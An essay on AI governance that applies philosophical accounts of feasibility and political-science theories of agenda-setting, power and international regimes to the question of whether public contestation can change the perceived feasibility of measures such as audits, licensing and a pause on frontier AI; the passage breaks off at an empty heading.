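# Whether public contestation can change the perceived feasibility of AI governance measures

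## What does it mean to call an AI governance measure feasible?

AI governance covers the laws, standards, international agreements and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators, researchers and campaigners have proposed many measures for these models, from compulsory safety reports to a halt on development. Opponents of a measure often call it infeasible without addressing whether it would be good. Such judgements affect which proposals policymakers take seriously. People use "infeasible" to mean several different things, and whether protest, campaigning or elections can change these judgements depends partly on which meaning is intended.

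Critics can call the same AI governance measure infeasible for different reasons, and any one of them could be right while the others are wrong. For example, a proposal might forbid a country's companies to train any model more capable than the best existing ones until regulators can reliably check that such models are safe. One critic says nobody could enforce the rule, because a company could train the model out of the inspectors' sight. Another says the bill would never pass the legislature. A third thinks the bill might pass and inspectors might enforce it at home, but rival countries would train such models anyway.

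The complaint about enforcement mixes two problems. Technical feasibility is whether the means exist, such as a way to detect a large training run or to measure a model's capability well enough to tell whether it has crossed a threshold. Administrative feasibility is whether some agency has the staff, money and legal powers to use those means. The complaint about the legislature is about political feasibility, or whether enough of the people who hold votes or vetoes will agree. The complaint about rivals is also political, but the people who have to agree are in other governments, and their refusal would stop the measure from working even if it passed.

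"Political feasibility" is a loose term. Erman observes in *What is Political About Political Feasibility?* that theorists use it either for all practical constraints together or for one kind of constraint, alongside economic and psychological ones. The narrower use is more helpful for AI, because proof that inspectors can detect training runs doesn't show that a measure can win enough votes.

### Two tests and a definition

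*Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) offers two tests, which *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) quotes in full. Under the binary test, an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome by some action, in given circumstances, only if the action is compatible with every hard constraint. A hard constraint is a limit that no political action can remove, such as a law of logic or physics. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives the example of a theory that requires every citizen to receive more than the average national income, which is logically impossible. A statute that required every AI developer to beat the industry's average safety score would fail for the same reason.

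Few serious proposals fail that way, so Lawford-Smith thinks the scalar test is more useful in politics. Under that test, one outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable, given soft constraints and assuming that each agent tries to achieve its outcome. The two agents may be different or the same. Soft constraints, such as hostile opinion or a missing institution, make success less likely but can change. Lawford-Smith's main kinds are economic, institutional and cultural.

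She also puts both tests into symbols. An outcome O is feasible in the binary sense if and only if some agent has an available action A such that P(O | A) > 0. Its scalar feasibility is

SF(O) = P(O | max A),

where max A is the best action open to any agent. The "max" matters. To find out how breakable a window is, she says, consider the chance that it breaks when someone throws a brick at it, and not when someone stares at it. By the same reasoning, the defeat of one badly drafted AI bill is weak evidence that the measure in it is infeasible, if a better draft or a different legislature would have given it a better chance.

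Lawford-Smith counts some temporary limits as hard, such as the absolute limit of a budget. But politics can raise a budget, so over a period of years it makes more sense to treat such limits as soft.

Both tests build on Brennan and Southwood's (2007) definition of feasibility, in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". They argue that possibility is too weak a standard, because someone with no medical training could conceivably perform brain surgery successfully, but it is not feasible for him. Requiring an action to be likely would be too strict. They give the example of a father who would get to his daughter's hockey game if he tried, but is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed. His going is feasible even though it is improbable. By similar reasoning, passing an audit law is feasible for a legislature that could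 do so by holding a vote, even if it has no intention of holding one.

Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, advises against setting a fixed threshold for a "reasonable" probability of success, because two options above it would both count as feasible and the difference in their odds would be ignored. He gives the example of strikers who could demand a 20% raise with a very low chance of success or a 10% raise with a very high one. Both are possible, but the odds are a good reason to settle for 10% if the workers are in severe need, while the gamble is easier to defend if they are not. Advocates who must choose between asking for AI licensing and asking for safety reports face a similar choice.

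### When nobody will try

These accounts all assess the chance of success assuming that the agent tries. Wiens (2012), in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, thinks that this gets ordinary usage wrong, because people often call something infeasible when those who would have to do it lack the will. He cites an economist who judged it more politically feasible to close loopholes in the US tax code than to raise taxes on millionaires. That judgement very probably reflects what politicians are willing to attempt, and an analysis that assumes they try cannot account for that willingness.

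Wiens prefers to define feasibility in terms of resources, which include money, technology, institutions and motivation. On this account, an outcome is infeasible if people could not, from their current position, attain enough resources to achieve it. He later weakened this claim in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, where being able to attain enough resources is still necessary for feasibility but no longer sufficient.

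Being unable to try is different from being unwilling to try. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so severe that he cannot even try to rescue a drowning man from water containing harmless jellyfish. He would succeed if he tried, but to many people it still seems wrong to call the rescue feasible for him. Gilabert's revised account deals with such cases by requiring that the agent be able to try, and by dividing the process into deciding to act, acting, and getting the result. Workers, for example, may find it much harder to start a strike than to win it once it has begun, or the reverse.

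An AI bill passes through the same stages. Somebody has to sponsor it and schedule a vote, a majority has to pass it, and then an agency has to make companies comply. A bill that dies in the first stage leaves no evidence about how it would have done in the others. One can write the point as a product (setting aside success by accident):

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try).

Suppose legislators have a 10% chance of taking up a measure and, if they do, a 60% chance of passing it and making it work. The overall chance of success is 6%. An observer who looks only at the 6% will think the measure hopeless, although the main obstacle is getting legislators to take it up. On the conditional accounts, the measure's feasibility is the 60%, but Wiens is right that people often mean something closer to the 6% in everyday talk of feasibility.

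Carey (2025) argues in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* that we don't have to choose between counting people's unwillingness as a limit on feasibility and ignoring it, because people use feasibility judgements for different purposes. It makes sense to ignore someone's unwillingness when deciding whether to blame them for inaction, but it would be irresponsible to ignore it when deciding where a campaign should focus its effort. In Carey's example, campaigners against capital punishment have good reason to think that voters will respond to the cost of executions and not to appeals to human dignity. The voters could respond to dignity, and may be at fault for not doing so, but the campaigners cannot make them.

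So a claim about feasibility needs an agent attached to it. Lawford-Smith's rule is that other people's motivation counts as a soft constraint on what an agent can achieve, while the agent's own motivation does not count at all. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, applies this to US health care: a senator who wants a reform bill to pass has only to vote for it, whereas campaigners have to spend time and money changing the minds of voters and politicians. When a campaigner calls AI licensing infeasible because senators oppose it, she describes an obstacle. When a senator says the same about his own vote, he describes a choice. (He does have ninety-nine colleagues, so for the bill as a whole he may be describing an obstacle as well.)

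The complaint about rivals is harder to fit in, because "the countries that develop advanced AI" are not an agent and have no common procedure for deciding anything. Southwood thinks this is a weakness in all the main accounts, since so many political questions concern groups of this sort. He points out that even if each member could do its part, the members might not be able to work together in the way that success requires. Lawford-Smith likewise resists calling the end of global poverty feasible merely because every country could take steps that would achieve it if all the others took them too. The third critic's doubt about a halt on AI training is of this kind. Someone could fully agree that each government is able to stop its own companies and still doubt that a halt is feasible.

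### Feasible by when

A claim about feasibility also needs to specify a time. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese now, but she can enroll in a class, and so is able to speak it later. An agency with no AI specialists cannot audit a frontier model this month, but it may be able to in three years if the legislature pays for specialists now. Wiens describes this as investment, in which people use some of their present political will and institutional capacity on reforms that expand what they can do later. Gilabert goes further and holds that when justice demands something people cannot yet achieve, they can have "dynamic duties" to expand their power to achieve it.

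This line of thought could excuse any proposal, since almost everything becomes possible after enough changes. Lawford-Smith guards against this by tying feasibility to a particular agent and a relevant period. The resources for changing constraints are also finite. Silva accepts that a small group of volunteers may have to choose between electoral reform and health care, and Hamlin stresses that actions which are feasible one at a time may not be feasible together. For example, the same inspectors cannot staff both an audit program and a licensing office. Lawford-Smith also requires an action to produce its outcome more or less stably, so a licensing law that the next legislature repeals would hardly qualify.

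### Actual feasibility, perceived feasibility and merit

A measure's actual feasibility is how likely decision-makers are to adopt it and make it work if they try. Its perceived feasibility is how likely they believe this to be. Hamlin draws a related distinction between what is feasible absolutely and what is feasible relative to the knowledge of the time. Space flight was feasible in the absolute sense in the early twentieth century, even though people did not yet know how to achieve it. Perceived feasibility can differ even from what is feasible relative to current knowledge, because politicians can be wrong about things that somebody already knows, such as how their own voters feel about AI.

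Zuolo's *Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* contains a reason to care about the perceived kind. Philosophers usually describe constraints from an outside observer's position, and Zuolo argues that an account meant to guide action should start from the agent's. People act on the constraints they think they face. Carey notes that pessimism has costs of its own here, since an overly gloomy forecast can steer people onto a path that closes off better options later. (Whether a belief that a measure will fail can itself make the measure fail is a further question.)

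Legislators' beliefs about feasibility matter most, because legislators sponsor bills and vote on them. Their staff's beliefs matter too, since staff often decide which ideas reach them. Officials judge whether they could enforce a rule, and heads of AI companies judge whether they could comply with it. The company heads' opinion carries weight with everyone else, but they also have a motive to slant it. Advocates choose what to ask for, and may drop a demand they think is hopeless before any legislator hears it. The public's beliefs have the least direct effect, though people who think a cause is lost may not write letters or attend hearings. These groups can disagree, so a survey of one group is weak evidence of what the others consider feasible.

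Whether a measure is feasible is separate from whether it would be good. Some philosophers define the infeasible as whatever has undue costs, but Southwood objects that "would this be extremely costly?" and "is this infeasible?" seem to be different questions. An AI company that calls an audit rule unworkable may only mean that the rule is expensive.

Public opposition somewhat complicates the separation. Ron (2025) argues in *Political Feasibility* that in a democracy, the resistance of other citizens can be an external obstacle to a shared goal or a sign that the goal itself has limits. Engineers don't face this question about the strength of steel. If advocates of a ban on frontier AI find that most voters oppose it, they have learned something about its chances and perhaps about its merits.

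### Contestation and the measures in dispute

Public contestation is open challenge to a policy or its justification by people outside government and industry leadership, through protest, campaigns, letters, local opposition or votes. It might change a soft constraint, for instance by turning voters against a legislator who blocks a bill, or it might correct a mistaken belief about the constraint without changing it. Evidence that contestation did one is not necessarily evidence that it did the other.

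It can also work through framing or salience. Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations count for more than others. A licensing rule looks different when it is presented as a product safety measure than when it is presented as a handicap in a race with China. Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they vote or act, regardless of which side they take. Legislators need not worry about a large majority in favor of AI audits if nobody in it would change their vote over the issue.

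The main measures in dispute, from least to most demanding, are these:

1. Transparency and incident reporting. Developers publish how they test their models and manage risks, and they notify the government when something goes seriously wrong. The state needs an office to receive the reports and a penalty for those who fail to file.
2. Third-party audits. Outside experts check what developers claim. This takes competent auditors with access to the models, and agreed standards for them to apply.
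3. Licensing, or a power to stop a release. Either a developer needs permission in advance, or an official can block a model. Somebody in government then has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and be ready to defend the decision against the company.
4. A pause or ban. Companies stop developing models above some level of capability, for a fixed period or indefinitely. Governments have to define the level and detect breaches, and unless other countries do the same, the work may simply move.

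The measures are ordered by how much they require of companies and governments. More demanding measures will often be less feasible, but not always, because feasibility depends on who is acting and when. In the United States, it depends heavily on preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. If Congress preempts state rules on AI, a state legislature may lack the power to pass even a modest reporting law, while Congress can still pass a stricter one. Under floor preemption, the federal rule sets only a minimum, and stricter state laws remain valid.

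## How do policy and regime theories explain which options count as feasible?

Several theories in political science bear on how a senator's staff come to believe that one AI bill could pass and another could not, although political scientists developed them mainly to explain why governments act on some problems and ignore others. The theories differ on who decides what looks feasible, and therefore on what protest or campaigning could do to change it.

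### Kingdon's multiple streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the 1970s, and published his theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon thought that noticing problems, developing options and choosing between them go on separately and in any order. He called these activities the problem, policy and politics streams, and argued that major change happens only when all three come together. The idea came partly from Cohen, March and Olsen's "garbage can" model of organizations (1972), in which people often have a solution first and then look for a problem to attach it to.

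Judgements of feasibility arise mainly in the policy stream, among congressional staff, budget analysts, academics and interest-group researchers. These specialists produce far more ideas than a legislature could consider, and most of the ideas die. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, list Kingdon's criteria for the ones that survive:

1. The proposal would work if someone implemented it. Kingdon called this technical feasibility, and it takes in administrative feasibility too.
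2. It fits the values of the specialists themselves.
3. Its expected costs are tolerable. Specialists often slim a proposal down until they are.
4. The public, or the part of it that matters for the issue, would accept it.
5. Elected politicians have a reasonable chance of being receptive.

Specialists usually forecast what the public and politicians would accept before anyone has asked them. An AI licensing rule could disappear because a few dozen staff assume that voters would hate it, and nobody would ever test that assumption. Perceived feasibility can differ from actual feasibility in this way for years without anyone noticing.

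A proposal can pass one of these tests in one setting and fail it in another. Cairney and Zahariadis describe a comparison of privatization in Britain, France and Germany in which technical feasibility was a bigger problem for British rail than for British telecoms, even though the general policy was the same in both industries.

Kingdon calls the slow work of making an idea acceptable "softening up". In a passage reproduced in University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, he describes advocates floating ideas, introducing bills and making speeches, then amending their drafts in response to the reaction and floating them again. So a bill that fails can still help the next one. It may expose drafting errors, and correcting them makes the measure easier to carry out, or it may simply make the idea familiar, which changes beliefs about the measure without changing the measure itself.

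Attention to problems shifts much faster. A focusing event, such as a crash or a disaster, can draw wide attention to an issue within days. But Kingdon found that such events rarely hold attention unless they reinforce a worry that people already had. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, believing that nothing feasible can be done about AI risk would make politicians less likely to treat it as a problem.

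In the politics stream, officials respond to what they take to be the "national mood", to feedback from parties and interest groups, and to changes in who holds office. When the streams meet, a policy window opens. It usually closes before anyone has used it, so advocates need a finished proposal before it opens. Kingdon called the people who attach their preferred solutions to problems as they arise "policy entrepreneurs".

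The theory implies that protest can draw attention to a problem, change officials' sense of the national mood, and help remove officials who block a bill, but cannot supply a workable draft at short notice. The law that passes after a wave of protest will therefore tend to be one that specialists had already drafted and made familiar to policymakers. If demonstrators demand a pause on frontier AI and the only finished bill requires safety reports, the likely result is a law requiring safety reports.

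This is hard to test. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 substantial applications of the theory published between 2000 and 2014, but few stay close to Kingdon's original concepts. Analysts also tend to identify a window after a law has passed, when the claim that one was open can hardly be wrong. A fair test would specify beforehand which proposals were ready and what would count as a window. Khan, Smith and Meyer (2025) object that the model gives too little weight to the media and public opinion. In Kingdon's account, the public has influence mostly through what officials and specialists believe about it.

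### Policy images and changes of venue

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then some change drastically. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) start from the limits of attention. A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving each to its own community of specialists. Congress and the president can attend to only a handful at a time, and large changes tend to occur when an issue reaches them.

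Baumgartner and Jones call one of these communities a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. A policy monopoly has an institution in charge and a supporting "policy image", which mixes facts with emotional appeal. The American civilian nuclear industry had such an image while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. Its monopoly began to collapse when opponents associated it with danger and environmental damage.

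Cairney (2011), in the chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, explains how insiders protect the prevailing image of an issue. They may say that the main problem is already solved and only implementation remains, or they may present the issue as so dull or technical that outsiders have no reason to join in. Frontier AI is easy to present this way. If the question is which benchmark best measures a model's capability, a handful of engineers can answer it, and a ban is not a possible answer. Many more people feel entitled to a view when the question is whether companies should be allowed to endanger the public. On this theory, an option looks feasible when it fits the prevailing image and falls within the powers of whoever is in charge.

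Outsiders who cannot change an issue's image inside one institution can try another, which is called venue shopping. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, give two American examples. The states took the lead on welfare reform. In the tobacco case, Mississippi's attorney general devised new legal theories and others copied them, until the industry agreed to a settlement that cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. In both cases, action in one place changed what seemed possible elsewhere. Federal preemption of state AI laws matters partly for this reason, because it could remove fifty places where someone might show that an AI rule works.

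The theory also explains the speed of change. Politics usually has negative feedback, in which pressure from one side produces pressure from the other. Occasionally it has positive feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely, as in bandwagons and threshold effects. Baumgartner and colleagues illustrate positive feedback with crime policy in the 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it rose together, amid riots in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three trends then diverged again. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that they cannot say which of the three was the main cause.

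This predicts that years of campaigning may achieve almost nothing, and then a modest further push may achieve a great deal. Reaching the national agenda is necessary for a major change but does not guarantee one, because legislators often weaken a reform when deciding on it. Any new institutions a reform creates can keep it in place long after the public has lost interest.

Public priorities also influence some decisions more than others. An essay by Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson in the same collection compares Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem with several kinds of government activity. They order these activities by "institutional friction", or how much institutions resist turning public priorities into outputs, and report that friction accounts for most of the differences in how closely the activities follow those priorities. A surge of public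 worry about AI should therefore affect hearings before it affects statutes, and it may never affect statutes. Baumgartner and Jones also cite Christopher Wlezien's finding that public opinion behaves like a thermostat, becoming more conservative when policy moves too far left and more liberal when it moves too far right. If opinion on AI policy works the same way, passing one law may reduce public demand for another.

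The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't predict when an image will break, so it is consistent with both a long period in which campaigners make no progress and a sudden success.

### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier, who introduced the advocacy coalition framework in 1988, thought researchers should study coalitions of allies over a decade or more. A coalition can include legislators, officials, company lobbyists, journalists and scientists. Shared beliefs unite its members, and Sabatier sorted these beliefs by how firmly people hold them. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, for example about liberty and security. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy area, such as the view that government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how large a model must be before its developer has to file a report.

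New evidence can change secondary beliefs fairly easily, but it rarely changes the policy core, because people interpret evidence in line with what they already think. Sabatier expected major change to come mostly from outside the policy area, through an economic crisis or a change of government that gives one coalition more power. Later versions of the framework added shocks inside the policy area and negotiated agreements, which become more likely when both sides find the stalemate intolerable. New York State made a major change when it banned hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas, while Colorado made a series of minor changes to its regulations.

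On this account, a feasible option is one that the dominant coalition can accept without giving up its core policy beliefs. Opponents of AI licensing, for example, might agree to incident reports but still refuse to let an official block a release. Contestation would change only the details unless it coincided with a shock or changed which coalition held power. A coalition can use favorable public opinion as a resource to recruit legislators, and public opinion is also one of the outside conditions that can shift.

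Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin (1987) also described a "devil shift", in which people in a dispute see their opponents as more malicious and more powerful than they are, and found signs of it in land-use conflicts around Lake Tahoe. Both sides can therefore underestimate what is feasible for them. For example, campaigners for AI audits who overestimate the industry's strength may settle for less than they could get.

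The theories can also be combined. *Who Is a Stream* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) places advocacy coalitions in Kingdon's rather abstract streams, alongside groups of experts and groups devoted to a particular policy tool. *Moving Policy Theory Forward* (Howlett, McConnell and Perl, 2016) argues for extending Kingdon's framework beyond agenda-setting and connecting it with Sabatier's. That would help in analyzing AI rules, which can still fail after they reach the agenda.

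### Power that keeps options off the agenda

Other theorists treat feasibility as a product of power rather than something that participants discover or argue about. They were responding to Robert Dahl, who studied power in New Haven by looking at who won open disputes over particular decisions. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this approach leaves out disputes that never start. They argued that people also have power if they can limit public discussion to issues that do them no harm. Bachrach and Baratz later called the result a non-decision.

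"Two Faces of Power" gives the example of a professor who resolves to attack an entrenched policy at the next faculty meeting but keeps quiet when the moment comes. He may fear looking disloyal, expect to be in a minority of one, or think the institution would shelve his proposal forever. The last two reasons are judgements of feasibility, which he can make without anyone threatening him. This is an anticipated reaction, in which someone holds back because of what he expects a powerful actor to do. A legislator who drops an AI bill after watching a political fund spend heavily against a colleague is in a similar position.

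Matthew Crenson tried to study this systematically in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He compared two neighboring steel cities in Indiana: East Chicago, which passed an air pollution ordinance in 1949, and Gary, which waited until 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had done little open lobbying on pollution. He argued that its reputation for power was enough to deter people from raising the issue, and that its evasiveness gave them nothing definite to fight. Using interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, he also found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

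Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) adds a third dimension of power to the first two, winning open disputes and keeping issues off the agenda. The third is shaping what people want or believe, so that they have no grievance to suppress. For example, someone who has never imagined that a government could refuse permission for an AI model will not consider whether this is feasible.

Critics such as Raymond Wolfinger and Nelson Polsby objected in the 1960s and 1970s that a conflict which doesn't happen leaves little to observe. Countless things fail to happen in any city, and a researcher needs some reason to attribute one of them to power. The people of Gary might have known about the smoke and preferred to keep their jobs. Crenson's comparison helps because the two cities were alike in many ways, but they differed in more than U.S. Steel's political reputation. Gary depended on one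 employer and had more to lose if that employer left. The fear of losing U.S. Steel could be seen as either a reasonable preference or the anticipated reaction that Crenson had in mind.

The objection is weaker against non-decisions than against Lukes's third dimension. Bachrach and Baratz required some grievance to exist, even a private one, and researchers can look for evidence of it. They might find drafts that a sponsor withdrew, staff who say in confidence that they favored a measure, or differences between what people tell a pollster and what they say at a hearing. They can also check whether challenges emerge when the powerful actor weakens, as John Gaventa did in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of an Appalachian mining valley. If people start complaining as soon as it becomes safer, their earlier silence probably wasn't consent.

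Anyone applying Lukes's theory has to show what people would have wanted if power had not influenced them, and comparisons alone seldom establish that. The theory is best treated as a reason to be careful with polls, because low demand for a measure might itself be an effect of power.

If Bachrach and Baratz are right, public contestation could matter without changing anyone's opinion. After a single visible defeat for the industry, people would see that they can survive opposing it, and proposals they had privately held back should follow quickly. If Lukes is right, contestation would first have to create the grievance, so its early effects would appear in what people consider a problem, well before any bill advances.

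### Big Tech in the multiple streams

The most developed application of these theories to AI combines Kingdon's streams with the concern about power. In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) argue that large technology companies now have influence in every stream. They treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that helped to concentrate power in these companies. They also add a technology stream, because the companies control the digital infrastructure on which many policy solutions depend.

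A research poster on the same project, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, sets out the mechanisms. In the problem stream, the companies hire leading researchers, fund academic work and sponsor journalism. In the politics stream, they lobby, finance political actors and exchange staff with government. The policy stream is the most relevant to feasibility, and the poster organizes it under two of Kingdon's criteria, acceptable values and technical feasibility. Deference to technical experts and market-friendly ideas makes the companies' solutions easier to accept, and the companies' ownership of infrastructure makes those solutions cheaper to carry out.

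If this is right, it weakens Kingdon's assumption that the streams are largely independent, so that no single actor can arrange for them to meet. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026), in *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, argue that Big Tech companies can change how policy windows emerge and who exploits them, though institutional and political constraints still limit what they achieve. Public backlash, for example, can still block the companies, as Taeihagh notes in *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools*, a 2026 feature from his university, NUS. He had expected more clashes between companies and governments, but found that generative AI had moved them towards "symbiosis".

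In a case study of Google, Li similarly concludes that the company uses its expertise to build assumptions about technical feasibility into formal AI regulations and standards. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) describes a "narrative power", close to Lukes's third dimension of power, by which companies make their preferred language about AI seem natural.

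This literature makes a good case that AI companies can influence what looks practical, but it is weaker on how much they do. Measuring that would require comparing officials' judgements before and after contact with a company, or comparing officials who depend on it for advice with others who do not. Companies could also be telling the truth when they say a rule won't work. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, points out that companies hold the relevant information about model design, data and internal organization. An official who relies on them may have a distorted belief about feasibility or the best one available, and often cannot tell which.

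### Policy regimes

Peter May and Ashley Jochim, in "Policy Regime Perspectives" (2013), ask why some laws hold up after they pass and others do not. They define a policy regime as the governing arrangements for dealing with a problem, which consist of shared ideas about their purpose, institutions that direct effort towards that purpose, and interests that support or oppose it. A regime is strong when people accept the purpose, the institutions work together towards it, and the supporters outweigh the opponents. Weak regimes produce policies that lack legitimacy, contradict each other or don't last.

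An AI audit law might have a well-staffed agency and still fail because nobody outside government cares whether it survives. Auditing firms could come to defend the law once their income depends on it, and so could business customers who come to rely on audit reports. The public affects the regime's ideas by accepting or rejecting the law's purpose, and its interests by organizing for or against the law. Contestation therefore matters as much after enactment as before, since it can prevent quiet repeal or break up a regime that took years to build.

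Schiff compares AI with four existing regimes: aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software. Aviation safety has strict rules, strong enforcement and an international agency, which makes it an attractive model for people who want AI licensing. But Schiff notes that narrow goals are easier to monitor than broad ones because they are easier to turn into tests and metrics. A regime that targets measurable bias in a single system may look more feasible than one that targets harm to society as a whole, even if the harm to society is larger. Schiff reports that government strategy documents tend to give industry expertise more weight than public engagement. If so, the people who judge which goals are practical often work in the industry that would have to meet them.

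### International regimes

Explaining the doubt that rivals would match a measure requires different theories, because no government can order the others to comply. International relations scholars have studied this problem under the heading of regimes since the 1970s. In Stephen Krasner's standard definition (1982), an international regime consists of "principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in some area. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, and norms are general rights and obligations. Rules are specific instructions, and decision-making procedures are the practices by which states make and carry out collective choices. For Krasner, changing rules or procedures is a change within a regime, while changing principles or norms changes the regime itself. A new reporting deadline for AI incidents would be a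 change within a regime, while an agreement that no state may train certain models would probably require changing the regime itself.

Regime theory is especially relevant here because it emphasizes expectations. A regime works partly because each state expects the others to keep to it. *Theories of International Regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1997) groups explanations of how these expectations arise into those based on power, interests and knowledge.

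In power-based theories, a regime is feasible when the strongest states want it and can reward or punish the rest. States also worry about relative gains, so they may refuse an agreement that benefits everyone if it benefits a rival more. Public contestation would matter mainly inside the few states that lead in AI, and only if it changed what those governments wanted. This view fits Taeihagh's remark that the US and China are each reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind.

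Interest-based explanations, which owe most to Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), deal with states that would gain from cooperating but fear that others will cheat. A simple game shows the problem. Two governments each choose whether to restrain their AI companies. Let *R* be a government's payoff when both show restraint, *P* its payoff when neither does, and *T* its payoff from racing ahead alone, with *T* > *R* > *P*. If the game repeats indefinitely and any breach ends cooperation for good, a government does at least as well by keeping its word when

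δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*),

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, it must value the next round at least half as much as the present one. If a domestic backlash against breaking the agreement lowers *T* to 4, the requirement falls to a third. Inspections help in another way, by shortening the time for which a cheat can profit undetected. But a backlash in one country does nothing to the other government's payoffs, so unequal public pressure may leave one side willing and the other not.

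Knowledge-based explanations start from the fact that governments often don't know what their interests are. Peter Haas argued that they then turn to "epistemic communities", or networks of recognized experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and what policy should achieve. His best-known case is the plan to clean up the Mediterranean, where governments that gave marine scientists a place in their ministries became stronger supporters of pollution control. The public has only a small role in this account, although it can press a government to consult experts or to distrust them. Haas's conditions are also hard to meet in AI. Researchers who disagree about whether frontier models could escape human control don't form an epistemic community on that question, though some of them may agree enough to form one on how to test a model.

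Robert Putnam's theory of two-level games (1988) gives domestic publics a more direct role. A negotiator has to reach a deal with foreign governments that legislators and interest groups at home will also accept. A wider range of acceptable deals makes international agreement easier. A narrow range can help a negotiator bargain, since she can truthfully say that her legislature would reject anything weaker, but too narrow a range prevents any deal. Protest in favor of AI limits would widen the range if it made legislators more willing to ratify a treaty, and narrow it if it made them reject every compromise. This mechanism is less reliable where the government controls the press, because the government can prevent an accident from becoming a focusing event.

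Antje Wiener argues in her work on norms, including *A Theory of Contestation* (2014), that dispute doesn't always weaken a regime. She distinguishes objecting to a norm from helping to work out what it should mean, and thinks the second can give a norm the legitimacy it needs. She also stresses that some people have far better access to these arguments than others. If states and citizens argue about what counts as an unsafe model, that might strengthen a rule against releasing one, but arguing about whether governments should be involved in safety at all probably won't. Researchers often can't tell which kind of argument they are watching until they see its results.

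### The Overton window

Many people in policy debates use a simpler model, the Overton window. Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, proposed in the 1990s that only some policies on any issue are politically acceptable at a given time. A politician who supports one outside this range risks losing office. Colleagues named the range after Overton following his death. In their version, politicians mostly follow the window, and it moves when ideas and social attitudes change.

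The window metaphor is a useful reminder that acceptability changes, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Using polls, bill sponsorship or the views of congressional staff might put the window's edge in different places. The metaphor also combines at least three of Kingdon's criteria, even though a proposal may offend specialists but appeal to the public, or please both and still be too expensive. Talk of pushing the window open makes it easy to forget that an extreme demand could discredit its advocates and leave fewer acceptable options than before. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether bold demands or small, cumulative wins do more to change what legislators will consider. The metaphor is compatible with either view, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

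### Predictions that cases can test

The theories overlap, and a single law may fit several of them. They differ more clearly on when a change happens, which proposal succeeds and what people believed beforehand.

| Theory | An option looks feasible when | Expected effect of contestation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Specialists have softened it up and expect the public and politicians to accept it | A law passes during a window, and it is one that was already drafted | Protest regularly leads to major laws that no specialist had prepared |
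| Punctuated equilibrium | It fits the prevailing image and the powers of the institution in charge | Little change for years, then a large one after a new image or venue | Policy changes steadily in proportion to pressure |
| Advocacy coalitions | The dominant coalition can accept it without giving up its policy core | Details change, but major change needs a shock, a new balance of power or a negotiated deal | Opponents abandon core beliefs because of campaigning alone |
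| Non-decisions | People expect no powerful actor to punish them for raising it | After one visible defeat for industry, proposals that people had held back appear | Private records show no grievances or abandoned proposals |
| Lukes's third dimension | People can imagine it and see a reason to want it | Ideas of what is a problem change before support for any bill does | Demand was already high and informed before contestation began |
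| Policy regimes | Ideas, institutions and interests all support it | Laws with organized supporters survive later attacks | Laws without such support last just as long |
| International regimes: power | The strongest states want it | Only contestation in leading AI states matters, and only if it changes their aims | Weaker states establish an effective regime over the leaders' opposition |
| International regimes: interests | States can detect cheating and value future cooperation | Domestic backlash makes a breach more costly | States keep to an agreement that they cannot monitor and would gain by breaking |
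| International regimes: knowledge | Experts agree and have access to governments | Little direct effect, unless it changes whom governments consult | Governments cooperate despite deep disagreement among experts |
| Contestation of norms | Those affected have helped to work out what the norm means | Argument about a norm's meaning strengthens it | Norms that nobody disputed prove just as durable |

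## Can a belief that a measure will fail make it fail?

Sponsoring a bill takes time, uses up favors and sometimes drives away donors, so a legislator has little reason to do it if she expects the bill to fail. But a bill that nobody sponsors cannot pass. A forecast of failure can come true because people act on it, even if the measure would otherwise have had a fair chance. How much this matters for AI depends on how often such forecasts are wrong. Research on how politicians misjudge their voters gives some indication.

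### An invented example

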